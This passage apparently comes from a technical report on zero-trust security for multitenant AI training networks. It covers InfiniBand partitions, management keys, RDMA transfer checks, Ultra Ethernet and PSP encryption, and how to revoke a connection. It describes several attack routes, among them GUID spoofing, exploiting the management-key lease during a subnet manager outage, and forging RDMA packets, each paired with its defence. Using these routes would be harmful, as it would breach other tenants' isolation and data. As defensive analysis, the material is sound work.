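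Every card and switch also belongs to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach them. NVIDIA's management software makes each node a full member of it unless the operator changes the setting. Tenants with separate partitions could therefore still communicate through the default one. Oracle makes its customers' machines limited members of the default partition, so they can use it to reach the subnet manager but not each other.

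Every machine in a customer's partition is a full member, so if an intruder takes over one node, the switches will let it contact every other node in that customer's cluster. Partitions also work poorly for separating virtual machines that share a network card. The switch port has to admit every partition that any of them uses, so only the card can keep the virtual machines apart.

### Forged hardware identifiers

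Partition membership depends on GUIDs. Oracle's engineers found that someone with root access to a machine can change them. NVIDIA's own security guide says that GUIDs are stored in the card's flash memory and that an untrusted card might report a false one. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, however, describes GUIDs as hard-coded and claims that this makes spoofing nearly impossible.

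If a tenant copies the GUID of another customer's card, the subnet manager may detect the duplicate and disable both cards, which lets the attacker disconnect the victim without breaking into anything. If the victim's machine is switched off, the subnet manager may find no duplicate and could place the attacker's card in the victim's partition.

Oracle prevents this with a fixed topology file. Each entry lists a switch, one of its ports, and the device and port that should be at the other end of the cable. It also records whether that device is a switch or a network card, because a compromised card could pretend to be a switch. If the subnet manager finds an unexpected GUID on a port, it disables that port and leaves the real owner's port alone.

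The file ties each identifier to a physical cable, which a remote tenant can't move. To produce it, Oracle records the GUIDs of all switches and cards while testing the racks at the factory, then combines them with the planned network layout. The operator has to update the file after every repair, or the subnet manager will treat a legitimate replacement card as unauthorized. Oracle automates these updates, which seems necessary for a network with thousands of cables.

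### False subnet managers

A tenant could also try to impersonate the subnet manager. Partition checks do not apply to subnet management packets, so a machine that can send them might reprogram switches and cards anywhere in the network.

InfiniBand's main defence is the management key, a 64-bit number that the subnet manager stores on each device. The device ignores any command to change its settings unless the command includes the key. Oracle says that most InfiniBand networks use the same management key for every device. Its own subnet manager gives each switch and card a different key and replaces the keys daily, so a stolen key works on only one device and for at most about a day. NVIDIA also recommends using separate keys and replacing them every 24 hours, and its software allows replacement as often as every ten minutes.

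The protection also depends on a setting that controls who can read the key. At the setting's lowest level, a device reveals its management key to anyone who sends the right request. NVIDIA recommends a level at which the device answers only management requests that include the key.

#### When the subnet manager is down

The InfiniBand specification deliberately weakens management keys so that an operator can regain control of the network if a subnet manager fails and nobody has a copy of its keys. A device that receives a wrong key reports it to the subnet manager and waits. If no answer arrives within the lease period, the device stops requiring the key.

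NVIDIA recommends a lease period of 60 seconds for management keys. During a subnet manager outage, an attacker could send a device a wrong key, wait a minute and then reprogram the device. Setting the lease to zero makes it unlimited, but may make it harder to recover after a real failure. A standby subnet manager makes a long outage less likely.

Oracle covers this case with a firewall in the network card. The card's firmware takes exclusive control of the interface for subnet management packets, so software on the host cannot send any. This setting needs protection because NVIDIA documents a one-line command that turns it off. Oracle locks the setting with a private key before the customer receives the machine.

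#### Taking over from the real manager

An attacker might instead ask the real subnet manager to hand over control. InfiniBand allows this so that a standby can take over, and the manager with the highest priority setting normally gets the role. Oracle gives its own manager the highest priority and requires a separate secret, the subnet manager key, for any handover. NVIDIA's software can also restrict the role to a list of approved GUIDs. The list alone would be weak protection against a tenant who can forge a GUID, so it works best together with the key and the topology file.

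### Request floods

The card's firewall blocks subnet management packets but not every message to the subnet manager's machine. Nodes need to request information from that machine, such as the route to another node, and a tenant could send enough requests to overwhelm it. The subnet manager can slow exchanges that it starts by waiting between queries, but this doesn't slow requests that nodes send.

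Oracle limits requests on the subnet manager's own network card by total rate, each node's rate, and the size of each node's bursts. NVIDIA's software can also limit how many operations each port may request per second, discarding the excess. For sensitive requests, such as a list of GUIDs, Oracle requires another key, which it changes regularly. Staff receive an alert when someone presents the wrong key.

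Rate limits work well against a single hostile node, but a tenant with several hundred nodes could keep each one under its limit and still use up much of the total capacity. This should not stop existing connections, but it might delay new ones for other customers.

### Roles in Oracle's InfiniBand network

The defences fit the components of SP 800-207 as follows.

| Part of the network | Zero-trust role |
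|---|---|
| Oracle's control plane | Policy engine, which assigns each machine to a cluster |
| Subnet manager | Policy administrator, which writes the partition tables |
| Partition checks in switches and cards | Enforcement points for tenant traffic |
| GUIDs and topology file | Evidence of a machine's identity |
| Management keys | Credentials for the subnet manager's orders |
| Management-packet firewall on the card | Enforcement point between the tenant and other devices' settings |
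| Rate limits and keys for sensitive requests | Enforcement point in front of the subnet manager |

The subnet manager also makes one decision itself when it disables a port that does not match the topology file.

Several of these defences exist only because the subnet manager shares a network with the tenants. On Oracle's Ethernet clusters, the authentication system is on another network, so a tenant cannot directly flood or impersonate it from the back-end network.

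An intruder who controls the subnet manager can put any port into any partition. The switches and cards would accept the commands because they would carry the right keys. Oracle therefore accepts changes to the partition configuration only through a protected internal system. If the subnet manager stops, the tables remain in the hardware and running jobs should continue, but the operator cannot add machines to a partition or remove them until the manager is running again.

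### Access lists and tenant routing tables

Ethernet switches must also separate the nodes they have admitted, which an operator can arrange by giving each tenant its own routing table on the switch. The switch looks up each packet in the table for the port it arrived on, and drops a packet addressed to another tenant if that table has no route to the tenant's addresses. This method separates whole tenants, so the operator needs a different one for exceptions.

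Labels can isolate groups of servers from one another while still letting them share storage. Oracle's *Using Exadata Secure RDMA Fabric Isolation* describes how its database machines do this for groups of database servers by putting two VLAN tags on RDMA traffic over Ethernet. One tag identifies the partition and the other gives the membership level, much like an InfiniBand partition key.

An operator can set finer rules with an access list, which allows or blocks packets by address, port number and protocol. An ordinary access list, like the address and port rules on a DPU, cannot separate two jobs on the same node or distinguish RDMA reads from writes.

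Access lists are small because switches keep them in TCAM, a memory that compares a packet with many rules at once but takes up a lot of chip space. NVIDIA's *Supported Route Table Entries* gives a limit of 1,000 IPv4 rules or 500 IPv6 rules for first-generation Spectrum switches with the default division of this memory. Even that limit applies only if the operator has chosen an update method that makes room for more rules. If an operator wrote a separate rule for each pair of sender and receiver, a job on 32 nodes would need 992 rules. A rule can cover a block of addresses, but that helps only if the scheduler puts a tenant's jobs on nodes with neighbouring addresses.

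The tables for ordinary forwarding are much larger. For the same generation of switches, NVIDIA's *Forwarding Table Size and Profiles* lists a capacity of 32,000 neighbouring IPv4 addresses. This is one reason to separate tenants with routing tables or labels and keep access lists for exceptions. Newer switches may hold more rules, and limits vary by manufacturer. Extreme Networks' *ACL limits issues* gives limits of 2,048 rules in one IPv4 list and 102,400 across all IPv4 lists on a device.

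#### How long an update takes

A switch can update its rules without interrupting traffic by writing a complete new set beside the old one and then switching over. NVIDIA's *Netfilter* explains that this method keeps half of the TCAM in reserve. Operators can turn it off to fit more rules, but an update then interrupts traffic if there is too little free space for the new rules. An operator with a nearly full TCAM might therefore hesitate to change a rule during a training run.

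Extreme Networks warns that new rules can take several minutes to reach the hardware when a device has too many lists or VLANs. A node with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection could send 3 terabytes in one minute, so an operator who needs to stop data theft should shut the port rather than wait for a new rule.

Changes to routes are usually faster. Many data centre switches use a protocol called BGP to tell one another about routes. *SRv6 for Deterministic Path Placement in AI Backends* (Filsfils, Camarillo et al., 2026) reports that after a link fails, BGP in a well-tuned network typically settles in tens of milliseconds to just under a second, but can take much longer when the failure affects many routes. Withdrawing a tenant's route involves similar messages, so it should take a similar time.

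### Bedrock: RDMA rules inside the switch

A programmable switch lets its operator choose which parts of a packet it reads and what it does with them. *Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) used this to check RDMA traffic over Ethernet. Its checks were written in P4, a language for programming network devices, and ran on a switch with Intel's Tofino chip.

Bedrock first checks where a packet came from, using a table in the switch that ties each node's address to a port. If an attacker with root access forges a victim's address, the packet arrives on the wrong port and the switch drops it. If the attacker uses their own address, the attack still fails because the receiving card detects that the packet does not belong to the victim's connection.

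This does not help when the attacker and the victim share a node, because their packets arrive on the same port. For that case, Bedrock runs eBPF programs on the hosts to record which process created each queue pair. When a process connects, the programs replace the receiver's queue pair number with the sender's own, and the switch later substitutes the correct one. A process therefore cannot address a queue pair unless it has an approved connection to it.

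The substitution relies on the host's kernel, so a tenant with root access could disable it. It also invalidates a checksum in the RDMA packet that the switch cannot easily recalculate, so Xing and colleagues turned the checksum off. They consider it redundant because Ethernet has its own. But each switch recalculates the Ethernet checksum, which can therefore miss an error that occurs inside a switch.

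#### Memory addresses in a small table

Bedrock can also check which memory a request would access and whether it would read or write. This gives much finer control than a partition key, but memory addresses are hard to match in TCAM. They are 48 bits long, and the Tofino chip can compare ranges of at most 20 bits, so the switch has to split each address into pieces and may need several entries for one rule.

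Xing and colleagues saved space in three ways. They let operators set rules for 4-kilobyte pages of memory instead of individual bytes. They put the start and end addresses in separate tables, which avoids storing every combination. And they moved the parts that many addresses share into ordinary memory, which is more plentiful. With memory sizes taken from three real systems, these changes let the switch hold from 26% more rules to almost seven times as many.

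Even so, a full set of access rules used 68.75% of the switch's TCAM. Bedrock's other functions, which authenticate senders, monitor traffic and keep logs, bring the total to about 90%. An operator who enabled all of them would have little room left for ordinary access lists.

#### Measured cost

In the researchers' tests, Bedrock blocked forged packets and requests for forbidden memory. It also limited each user to 1,000 queue pairs, which stopped an attacker from using up all of a server's queue pairs. The switch logged each request without copying the data, providing the audit trail that RDMA normally lacks. One processor core was enough to receive the logs.

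The slowdown was small, with requests in a standard database test taking 3.2% longer on average and throughput falling by 1.0%. Setting up a queue pair took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. Xing and colleagues used 25-gigabit network cards, far slower than those in current training clusters, so the result does not show how the design would perform in one. However, switch chips process packets at a nearly constant speed. Delays on the Tofino varied by less than half a microsecond, compared with up to 12 microseconds on a programmable network card.

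Xing and colleagues compared list prices and found that the switch was also cheaper for its capacity, at $2.70 per gigabit per second versus $13.80 for a programmable card.

Chen and colleagues, who built the DPU-based JANUS, point out that Bedrock does not check the messages that open and close RDMA connections. An attacker might therefore disconnect a victim with a forged message. Bedrock also needs to read RDMA headers, so it could not apply its memory rules to packets the cards had encrypted.

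### What happened to programmable switches

Bedrock's hardware, Intel's Tofino chip, is no longer on sale. In January 2023, McKeown (2023) confirmed in *Intel's commitment to P4* that Intel would stop developing the next generation of Tofino chips but keep selling the existing ones. Intel (2024) then announced that it would discontinue those too, with last orders in October 2024 and last shipments in February 2025.

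Owners can still use their Tofino switches. According to a later reply in the forum thread *Intel(r) Tofino(tm) Family, TNA, and P4Studio questions* (2022), Intel has released much of the software as open source, enough to write programs and test them in a simulator. But running a real switch requires drivers that Intel planned to stop distributing after January 1, 2026, so a buyer of used equipment may be unable to operate it.

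Other programmable devices exist, but many are network cards. *New Dawn of P4* (Chatterjee, 2025) lists 400-gigabit cards from Intel and AMD and a family of switches from Xsight Labs. Chatterjee, who works at Intel, also says that uncertain plans and supply for switch chips are a problem for P4. An operator could write Bedrock's checks for another chip, but would have to rework the tables to fit its memory. The DPU now looks like the safer choice for detailed RDMA rules, and NVIDIA's *What Infrastructure Belongs in a Zero-Trust Multitenant AI Network?* (2026) recommends it as the enforcement point even though NVIDIA also sells switches.

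### Simpler switches in the largest clusters

The largest training networks are moving control from the switch to the network card for a different reason. Training traffic consists of a few very large flows, which conventional switches often send over the same link while other links are idle. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes a design in which the card chooses the path instead. OpenAI and Microsoft use this design in their largest training clusters.

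The card writes the list of switches for each packet into an outer address, for example leaf switch 1, spine switch 5 and leaf switch 3. Each switch removes its own entry and forwards the packet to the next. The switches keep no record of individual connections and do not run BGP. If a link fails, the sending card picks another path within microseconds.

This design changes who has to be trustworthy. Filsfils and colleagues assume that one organisation runs the whole network and warn that a compromised host could send traffic along paths the operator did not intend. They advise operators to restrict which programs may send such packets and which paths each host may use. A switch next to the node could still filter by port or address, but the design does not depend on this filtering.

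At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle divides the network into several independent planes. The host's network card and a central control plane, rather than the switches, keep each tenant on its assigned planes. Oracle normally supplies the card's firmware but lets some important customers write their own. Letting a customer do so is reasonable when that customer occupies the whole cluster. If several customers shared the cluster, one who wrote the firmware could remove the restriction to assigned planes, so the operator would need a check at the switch port.

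## RDMA transfers after the connection is open

Once an RDMA connection is open, a process can send data over it for weeks without another request to either node's operating system. DPUs and switches can filter the packets on the way, but they apply rules and labels chosen earlier. In a cluster without such filters, only the receiving network card checks a transfer before it changes the receiver's memory.

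### What the receiving card checks

Suppose a process on node B has registered 1 gigabyte of memory for remote writing and given the remote key to a process on node A. The process on A then writes 64 kilobytes into that memory. Engineers call this a one-sided operation because the process on B does nothing.

1. The process on A places a work request in its send queue and writes to its card's doorbell register.
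2. A's card reads the data and divides it into 16 packets of 4,096 bytes. The first packet carries the destination address, the remote key and the total length. Every packet carries the number of the destination queue pair and a sequence number.
3. B's card finds the queue pair and checks that the sequence number is the one it expects. It then looks up the remote key and checks that the memory region allows remote writes, belongs to the same protection domain as the queue pair, and contains the whole address range.
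4. If everything matches, the card writes the data to memory and acknowledges it. If the key or the range is wrong, the card refuses the write and reports an error to A.

Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2020) point out in *sRDMA* that the network card performs RDMA requests entirely by itself, so neither node's kernel can act as an enforcement point.

The third step is an access check. For example, it prevents a faulty program on A from overwriting memory outside the region. But it falls well short of the decision that SP 800-207 describes, because the remote key carries no information about the user or the state of A's software, and it has no expiry date. The key works until the process on B deregisters the memory or exits.

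The operator also has no part in issuing the key. The tenant's program creates it and controls who receives it. If the program gives the same key to 50 nodes, it cannot later revoke the key for just one of them.

The host also keeps no record of the transfers. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* (2020) lists unauditable data access among the problems that switching to RDMA creates for storage systems. After a break-in, an operator may be able to tell which nodes had connections to B, but not which parts of B's memory they read.

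### Weak keys and forged packets

*ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) describes ways to get past the card's check, using weaknesses in both InfiniBand's design and the cards that implement it. Some of the numbers that the check compares were easier to predict than they should have been, and an attacker who had them could forge packets that the receiving card would accept. The possible results included impersonating another machine, reading or changing memory without permission, and disrupting connections. In a talk, Taranov (2021) reported ten vulnerabilities, six attacks that the team carried out, and eight mitigations. Rothenberger and colleagues say that operators could deploy the paper's mitigations in existing networks.

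*NeVerMore* (2022), a later study by Taranov and others, concerns attackers on the same machine as their victim. It shows that a user without administrator rights could insert packets into any RDMA connection on the shared card, including the kernel's own. The kernel prevents this on ordinary network connections.

The researchers also inserted packets into connections between machines protected by IPsec, a standard method of encrypting network traffic. IPsec can confirm that a packet came from the right machine, but an RDMA packet does not contain the number of the queue pair that sent it, so the receiver cannot distinguish the victim's process from the attacker's. This is a serious problem for operators who put several tenants on a node, but a much smaller one for those who give each node to a single user.

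Card makers can make keys harder to predict by changing firmware or drivers. Adding the missing sender number is harder because it requires a new packet format, and cards of different makes and ages have to work together. RoCE, the common form of RDMA over Ethernet, took its transport protocol largely unchanged from InfiniBand, which was designed more than 25 years ago. Taranov recommends adding the sender's number, and also suggests authentication in the application, a secure transport protocol, or detection in the network, as Bedrock does. The larger fixes have come in new protocols, while clusters that use InfiniBand or RoCE still have the old packet format.

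### Authenticating every packet

sRDMA, published a year before ReDMArk, is one such secure transport. Taranov and colleagues argue that RDMA's access tokens give only weak protection because anyone who can read the traffic can copy them. An attacker on the network could also alter the data on its way. If the destination memory holds program code, the attacker could then make the receiver run code of their own.

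In sRDMA, the sender's and receiver's network cards share a secret key. The sender's card uses it to compute a short code from the packet and attaches the code. The receiver's card repeats the computation and rejects the packet if the results differ. An operator can choose to authenticate only the header or the whole packet, and can also have the card encrypt the data. Authenticating only the header takes the least computation because the work does not grow with the amount of data, but it lets an attacker change the data.

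Authentication uses some bandwidth as well as computation. Ultra Ethernet, a newer protocol with a similar mechanism, adds 28 to 32 bytes to each packet. That is less than 1% of a 4,096-byte payload but up to half of a 64-byte one, so training traffic loses a much smaller share of its bandwidth than a database that sends small requests. The computation needs dedicated circuits to keep up with the network, as RoCE BALBOA's encryption showed at 100 gigabits per second. Taranov and colleagues built sRDMA on programmable network adapters, which are more flexible than dedicated circuits but usually slower at this work.

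A valid code proves only that the sender has the secret key. Someone has to decide whether the sender should still have it, and the speed of the network limits how often they can do that.

### How long a decision may take

A link of 400 gigabits per second carries 50 gigabytes per second. At that rate, a 4,096-byte payload takes

4,096 bytes ÷ 50 billion bytes per second ≈ 82 nanoseconds.

Headers make the real interval slightly longer. A busy link therefore delivers about 12 million packets per second.

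Wang and colleagues put the time for a separate daemon on the same node to make a decision at 20 to 35 microseconds. In that time, a 400-gigabit link delivers 240 to 430 packets, or 1 to 1.75 megabytes, and an 800-gigabit link delivers twice as much. A full policy engine would be slower, because it may have to look up the user's project and the node's patch level on another machine, while the daemon only compares a request with a quota.

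Holding packets while the card waited for an answer would take 1.75 megabytes, which is most of the on-chip memory of a ConnectX-6, and the card needs that memory for its connections. A daemon that makes one decision at a time would still fall behind at once, so the operator would need 240 to 430 of them in parallel for each link. Even the 0.13-microsecond check that MTRDMA makes inside the tenant's process takes longer than the interval between two packets.

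| | Each packet | Each connection | Each job |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the decision occurs | About 12 million times a second per link | When a process creates a queue pair | When the scheduler starts the job |
| Available information | Addresses, labels and keys in the header | Process, user and often the other end | User, project, nodes and deadline |
| Effect of a 20 to 35 µs decision | Traffic stops | Creating a queue pair takes about 8 to 15% longer | None that a user would notice |
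| How long the decision stands | One packet | Until the queue pair closes, possibly weeks | Until the job ends |

A decision for each message falls between the first two columns. It would at least double the time to send a 1-megabyte message, which is about 20 microseconds, but would add less than 2% for a 100-megabyte message. However, a program that approved messages would have to sit on the data path, which RDMA keeps clear of such software.

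Asking the decision point about every packet would take too long, but each packet can be compared with an earlier decision, as partition checks already do at full speed. An operator can also review open connections in the background. At 35 microseconds each, a daemon could review 10,000 connections in about a third of a second, and could repeat this every minute without delaying any traffic. SP 800-207 accepts periodic checks of this kind. They are useful only if the operator can close a connection that fails, which is harder than reviewing it.

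### The disagreement over encryption

NIST's two documents give different advice about traffic inside a cluster. SP 800-207 calls for all communication to be secured, wherever it takes place. A machine inside the organisation's own network has to meet the same requirements as one outside, and the protection should keep data secret, prevent tampering and authenticate the sender.

The 2025 draft of SP 800-234 is more lenient. Guo and colleagues expect normal encryption on connections from outside the system but say that encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time". They suggest instead using private networks that outside traffic cannot reach, for example to carry the messages that parallel programs exchange. Similarly, a user needs multi-factor authentication to enter the system but may then connect from node to node under the same identity without repeating it.

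A private network keeps outsiders away from the traffic but doesn't protect it from an intruder who already controls a node, which is the case zero trust is meant to address. In SP 800-207's terms, the network is a large implicit trust zone. That may be acceptable for a laboratory that trusts its users, but much less so for a cloud provider whose customers don't know one another.

The two documents disagree less than they appear to, because Rose and colleagues ask for the most secure method available, and Guo and colleagues argue in their draft that encryption isn't yet available with acceptable overhead. They add that it may become feasible as hardware improves. The final version of May 2026 still describes its guidance as practical and "performance-conscious".

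The case for encrypting RDMA transfers now is that computation has become much cheaper. Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* that the cost of a transistor has fallen by a factor of more than 100,000 since InfiniBand was designed, while usable network bandwidth has grown only about a hundredfold. A designer can therefore use over 1,000 times as much computation on each bit as InfiniBand's designers could. Hoefler and colleagues wrote the Ultra Ethernet standard, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the trend helps explain why access tokens seemed sufficient in 2000 and why encryption in the network card is realistic now.

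### Ultra Ethernet's job identifiers

Ultra Ethernet is an open standard for AI and supercomputer networks. It runs over ordinary Ethernet switches but replaces the RDMA transport that RoCE inherited. AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Intel and Microsoft began the work in 2022, and the consortium they formed published version 1.0 in June 2025.

The standard has no queue pairs. Each write packet carries a 24-bit job ID, a process number, a number for the receiving context within that process, a memory key and the destination address. The receiving card looks up the job ID in a table of the jobs on its node, finds the process, and then finds the memory the key refers to. Because every packet carries this information, the card can place packets in memory in whatever order they arrive.

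Unlike a remote key, the job ID identifies the job a packet belongs to. Hoefler and colleagues base authorisation on it, so a trusted service has to assign it. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* describes a fabric service that creates and ends jobs along with their network endpoints, which can communicate only with endpoints in the same job. The job ID thus carries the scheduler's decision about a job in the packet itself, much as a VNI does on Slingshot. But it does not identify the user or record whether the job's permission is still valid.

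Removing queue pairs also changes where an operator can intervene. MIT's firewall and the MasQ system control RDMA by controlling how connections open. Ultra Ethernet has no separate exchange to control, because the card sets up the state for a new pair of endpoints when the first packet arrives. The operator has to make the decision earlier, when an endpoint joins a job.

A tenant who could write packets by hand or alter them on the network could forge a job ID, because the ID is not secret. The ID is therefore reliable only if the network cards fill in the field themselves or the standard's encryption protects the packets.

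### Ultra Ethernet's shared keys

The optional security layer groups endpoints into secure domains, each of which can contain one or more jobs. A management service decides which endpoints belong to each domain and gives every member the same secret key. In SP 800-207's terms, the service acts as a decision point, and the members' cards are enforcement points that drop any packet without a valid code.

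The cards encrypt with AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects tampering. They can use the shared key directly, or derive a different key for each sender from the shared key and the sender's address. Operators can choose which parts of a packet to encrypt. Leaving more unencrypted helps with monitoring but reveals more to anyone intercepting the traffic.

Hoefler and colleagues call this a zero-trust model, meaning that the endpoints do not have to trust the switches. SP 800-207 requires more. According to heise online's *Ultra Ethernet is ready*, each member of a group trusts all the others, so the domain is an implicit trust zone with an encrypted boundary. An intruder who takes over one node can send valid packets to every other node in its domain. An operator can limit the damage by creating a domain for each job, but this means more keys to manage.

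The encryption comes closer to what zero trust requires in one respect, because each key is safe for only a limited number of packets. Hoefler and colleagues put the limit between 2²⁷ and 2³⁴·⁵, depending on the security assumptions. At 12.2 million packets per second, a single sender would reach the lower limit in 11 seconds and the upper one in about 33 minutes. Permissions would therefore expire often if members had to ask the management service for each new key. But the standard also lets cards derive the next key automatically from a packet counter, which avoids the delay and leaves the service no chance to refuse. An operator who wants regular decisions also has to schedule changes of the shared key.

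The layer also leaves some gaps by design. Switches have to mark packets to signal congestion and may cut off the data of packets they cannot deliver, so the cards cannot authenticate those changes. The standard limits the risk with rules such as forbidding a shortened packet from opening a new exchange. The protection also ends at the card, so another mechanism has to secure the data between the card and host or GPU memory.

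### PSP and Falcon

Google's PSP protocol, whose specification the company released in 2022, gives each connection its own key. The receiving card derives the key from a master secret, which it does not share, and an identifier that the sender includes in every packet. This way, the card does not have to store a key for each connection. When a connection opens, software requests a key from the receiving card and passes it to the sender over an already secure channel.

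A stolen key therefore exposes one connection, rather than a whole group as in an Ultra Ethernet domain. Unlike a remote key, it also expires when the card retires the master secret behind it. But the two sides must arrange a key for every connection, which Ultra Ethernet's shared keys avoid. Falcon, Google's hardware transport, can carry RDMA operations and encrypt them with PSP.

The software that hands out the key has to decide who may connect, because neither PSP nor Falcon does. It can consult a decision point because it runs before the fast path begins. PSP then binds packets to the approved connection. If the software gives a key to a process without checking its user or job, the encryption will protect a connection that should have been refused.

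### What operators can buy in 2026

The standards define encryption, but it is less clear which products support it. Lockwood's *Ultra Ethernet* describes AMD's 400-gigabit Pollara card as "Ultra Ethernet ready" and as supporting many of the standard's features, but does not say whether these include encryption. In *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking*, Vaidya (2026), a Broadcom engineer, describes the company's 800-gigabit Thor Ultra card as supporting improved versions of RoCE and MRC, the protocol in OpenAI's and Microsoft's largest clusters. He lists Ultra Ethernet's group keys and PSP as security options for back-end networks, but does not say which of them the card supports.

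Chip designers can license the encryption separately. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ultra Ethernet Security (UET‑TSS) Tailored For AI And HPC* promotes Rambus circuit designs that handle up to 1.6 terabits per second. These designs are meant to be built into future cards, so they show that fast encryption is possible but not that customers can install it today.

The standard is also still changing. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list clarifications to the scope of memory keys and to a step in the encryption. An operator buying cards now should ask for a measurement taken with encryption on, because "ready" may refer only to the transport. IPsec remains the usual choice for existing RoCE clusters, subject to the speed limits Heer and colleagues reported for BlueField cards.

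### Additions performed in the switch

End-to-end encryption conflicts with a technique that speeds up training. After each step, the GPUs usually have to add up the corrections each has calculated for the model and share the total, an operation called an all-reduce. If three nodes hold 3, 5 and 9, each must end up with 17.

The nodes can sum their data by passing partial sums around a ring. Each node sends almost twice the size of its data, because the sums go around once to accumulate and again to distribute the total. Some switches can do the addition themselves. Each node then sends its data once and receives the total once, which nearly halves the traffic it sends.

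To add the numbers, the switch has to read them. With AES-GCM, it receives encrypted blocks whose sum means nothing, and any change it makes to a packet causes the receiver to reject it. Some specialised forms of encryption do allow addition on encrypted numbers, but AES-GCM does not. The operator has four other choices:

- **Trust the switch with the key.** Hoefler and colleagues mention switches that compute as possible endpoints in Ultra Ethernet. Such a switch could join the secure domain, but it would then hold a key to that domain's traffic, in a design whose aim was to avoid trusting switches.
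- **Encrypt each cable separately.** MACsec, a standard for Ethernet links, does this. The switch decrypts every packet, performs the addition and encrypts the result for the next link. Someone who taps a cable learns nothing, but someone who controls the switch can read everything.
- **Leave these additions unencrypted.** They make up much of the traffic in many training jobs, so this gives up much of the benefit.
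- **Add the numbers on the nodes.** The network carries more traffic, but the encryption remains intact from card to card.

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) demonstrates AES-128 encryption inside a programmable switch. This approach has a weakness similar to MACsec's because the switch handles readable data. It also leaves data unencrypted on the cable between the node and the switch.

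For a company that owns the whole cluster, encrypting traffic on each cable is a sensible compromise, since its staff control the switches. A tenant who does not trust the cloud provider's network needs encryption from card to card and must accept slower additions. That encryption also rules out Bedrock's memory checks, although Ultra Ethernet's option to leave some fields readable may allow simpler rules.

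### Ending a live connection

An operator who decides to withdraw permission from a running job has to make a change that the hardware enforces. The available changes differ mainly in how much they cut off and who could prevent them.

| Action | What stops | What the operator relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Put a queue pair into its error state or destroy it | One connection | Software that controls the queue pair |
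| Deregister a memory region | Everyone's remote access to that region | The process that registered it |
| Kill the job's processes | All their connections | The node's kernel |
| Remove the node from its partition | All its traffic in that partition | The subnet manager and the switches |
| Change the key of a secure domain | Encrypted traffic from members without the new key | The management service and the other members' cards |

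Destroying a queue pair is the most precise action, but on a bare-metal node the tenant controls the software that would do it. If node B belongs to someone else, the operator could instead close B's queue pair, which makes B's card discard whatever A sends to it.

Deregistering memory makes its remote key useless to every machine, including those that still have permission. Registering the memory again and distributing a new key takes time. In *Patronus*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2023) report a common belief that detailed control of RDMA permissions is impractical, and say that existing systems for sharing memory between machines therefore do without protection. Their system is designed to change permissions quickly enough to provide both protection and speed. It shows that the belief is too pessimistic for systems built around fast permission changes, but existing training software would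 have to adopt a similar design to benefit.

Killing the processes works without the program's cooperation, but the connections may briefly outlast the processes. Wang and colleagues explain that after a crash or a forced kill, the kernel reclaims the queue pairs and memory regions on its own schedule, without notifying other software. Their daemon subscribes to kernel notifications of process deaths and also scans for deaths it missed. It records each process's start time because Linux reuses process numbers, and the daemon could otherwise release a new process's resources by mistake. An operator who automates revocation needs to take the same precautions and should confirm that the queue pairs and memory regions are gone before giving the node to another tenant.

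Removing a node from its partition is the safest choice against a hostile tenant because the switch enforces the removal. It is also the least selective choice, because it disconnects every process on the node that uses the partition.

In Ultra Ethernet, the management service can add and remove members of a secure domain with the help of an epoch number that it controls and that packets carry. If an intruder may have copied the shared key, the service has to issue a new one to the remaining members. Receivers can hold both keys during the change so that traffic continues, but the removed node may still be able to send until they discard the old key. It can also still decrypt any traffic it recorded under that key.

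Speed matters as much as precision, because no form of revocation recovers data that has already left.

Revocation also does damage when the suspicion is wrong, since disconnecting one node usually halts the whole training job until it restarts from its last saved state. An operator might therefore let an automatic system disconnect a node only on strong evidence, and send weaker signals to a person. When the evidence is strong, it makes sense to block the node at the switch first, because that does not depend on anything the intruder may control. The operator can then kill the processes and clean up the node.

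## GPU-direct transfers and memory access over NVLink

Most of the data a training job exchanges starts and ends in GPU memory. GPUDirect RDMA moves it without a copy in the node's main memory, and NVLink also bypasses the network card. Each saves time by removing a component from the path, which also removes a place where an operator could have put a check.

### From one GPU to another across the network

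Suppose a process on node A needs to write a block of results from its GPU into the memory of a GPU on node B. Both processes first register their GPU memory for RDMA. The Linux kernel handles registration of main memory itself, but for GPU memory the network card's driver has to call NVIDIA's kernel driver. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* explains that NVIDIA's driver pins the memory, so it stays in place, and gives it an address on PCIe, the bus that connects the devices inside a node. The network card can then read and write GPU memory as if it were main memory.

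| Stage | Available check | Does host software see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both processes register GPU memory | Kernel drivers of the GPU and the network card | Yes |
| The process on A queues a transfer | A's card checks that the process registered the memory | The kernel does not |
| A's card reads the GPU over PCIe | IOMMU, if the operator uses it | No |
| Packets cross the network | Rules on a DPU or network card, labels at the switch | No |
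| B's card receives the packets | Remote key and address range | No |
| B's card writes to the GPU over PCIe | IOMMU, if the operator uses it | No |

Pinning can take milliseconds, so NVIDIA advises programs to leave memory pinned after a transfer and reuse it for the next one. As a result, the network card keeps its access to the memory long after the transfer that needed it. GPUs also usually expose memory in 64-kilobyte pages, so a small buffer may share its page with unrelated data, and only the network card's range check stops remote machines from accessing the rest of the page.

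NVIDIA's driver can withdraw a mapping by calling a function in the network card's driver, which has to wait for unfinished transfers and delete its references to the memory. NVIDIA lists two events that trigger this call, the program freeing the memory and the program exiting. A policy change does not trigger it, so an operator who wants to withdraw access has to kill the process, as with other RDMA connections. Some drivers use persistent mappings, which do not support the call.

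### The IOMMU and PCIe access control services

The IOMMU can check the two PCIe stages. It translates the memory addresses that devices use and blocks requests for addresses a device has no permission to reach. According to AMD's *Input-Output Memory Management Unit (IOMMU)*, this protection covers both main memory and the memory that other devices expose on the bus.

However, traffic between two devices can bypass the IOMMU. In many nodes, a GPU and a network card connect to the same PCIe switch, which can pass requests directly between them. Access control services (ACS) are settings on that switch that send these requests up to the CPU instead, where the IOMMU checks them. An operator who wants to check transfers between devices therefore needs both ACS and the IOMMU.

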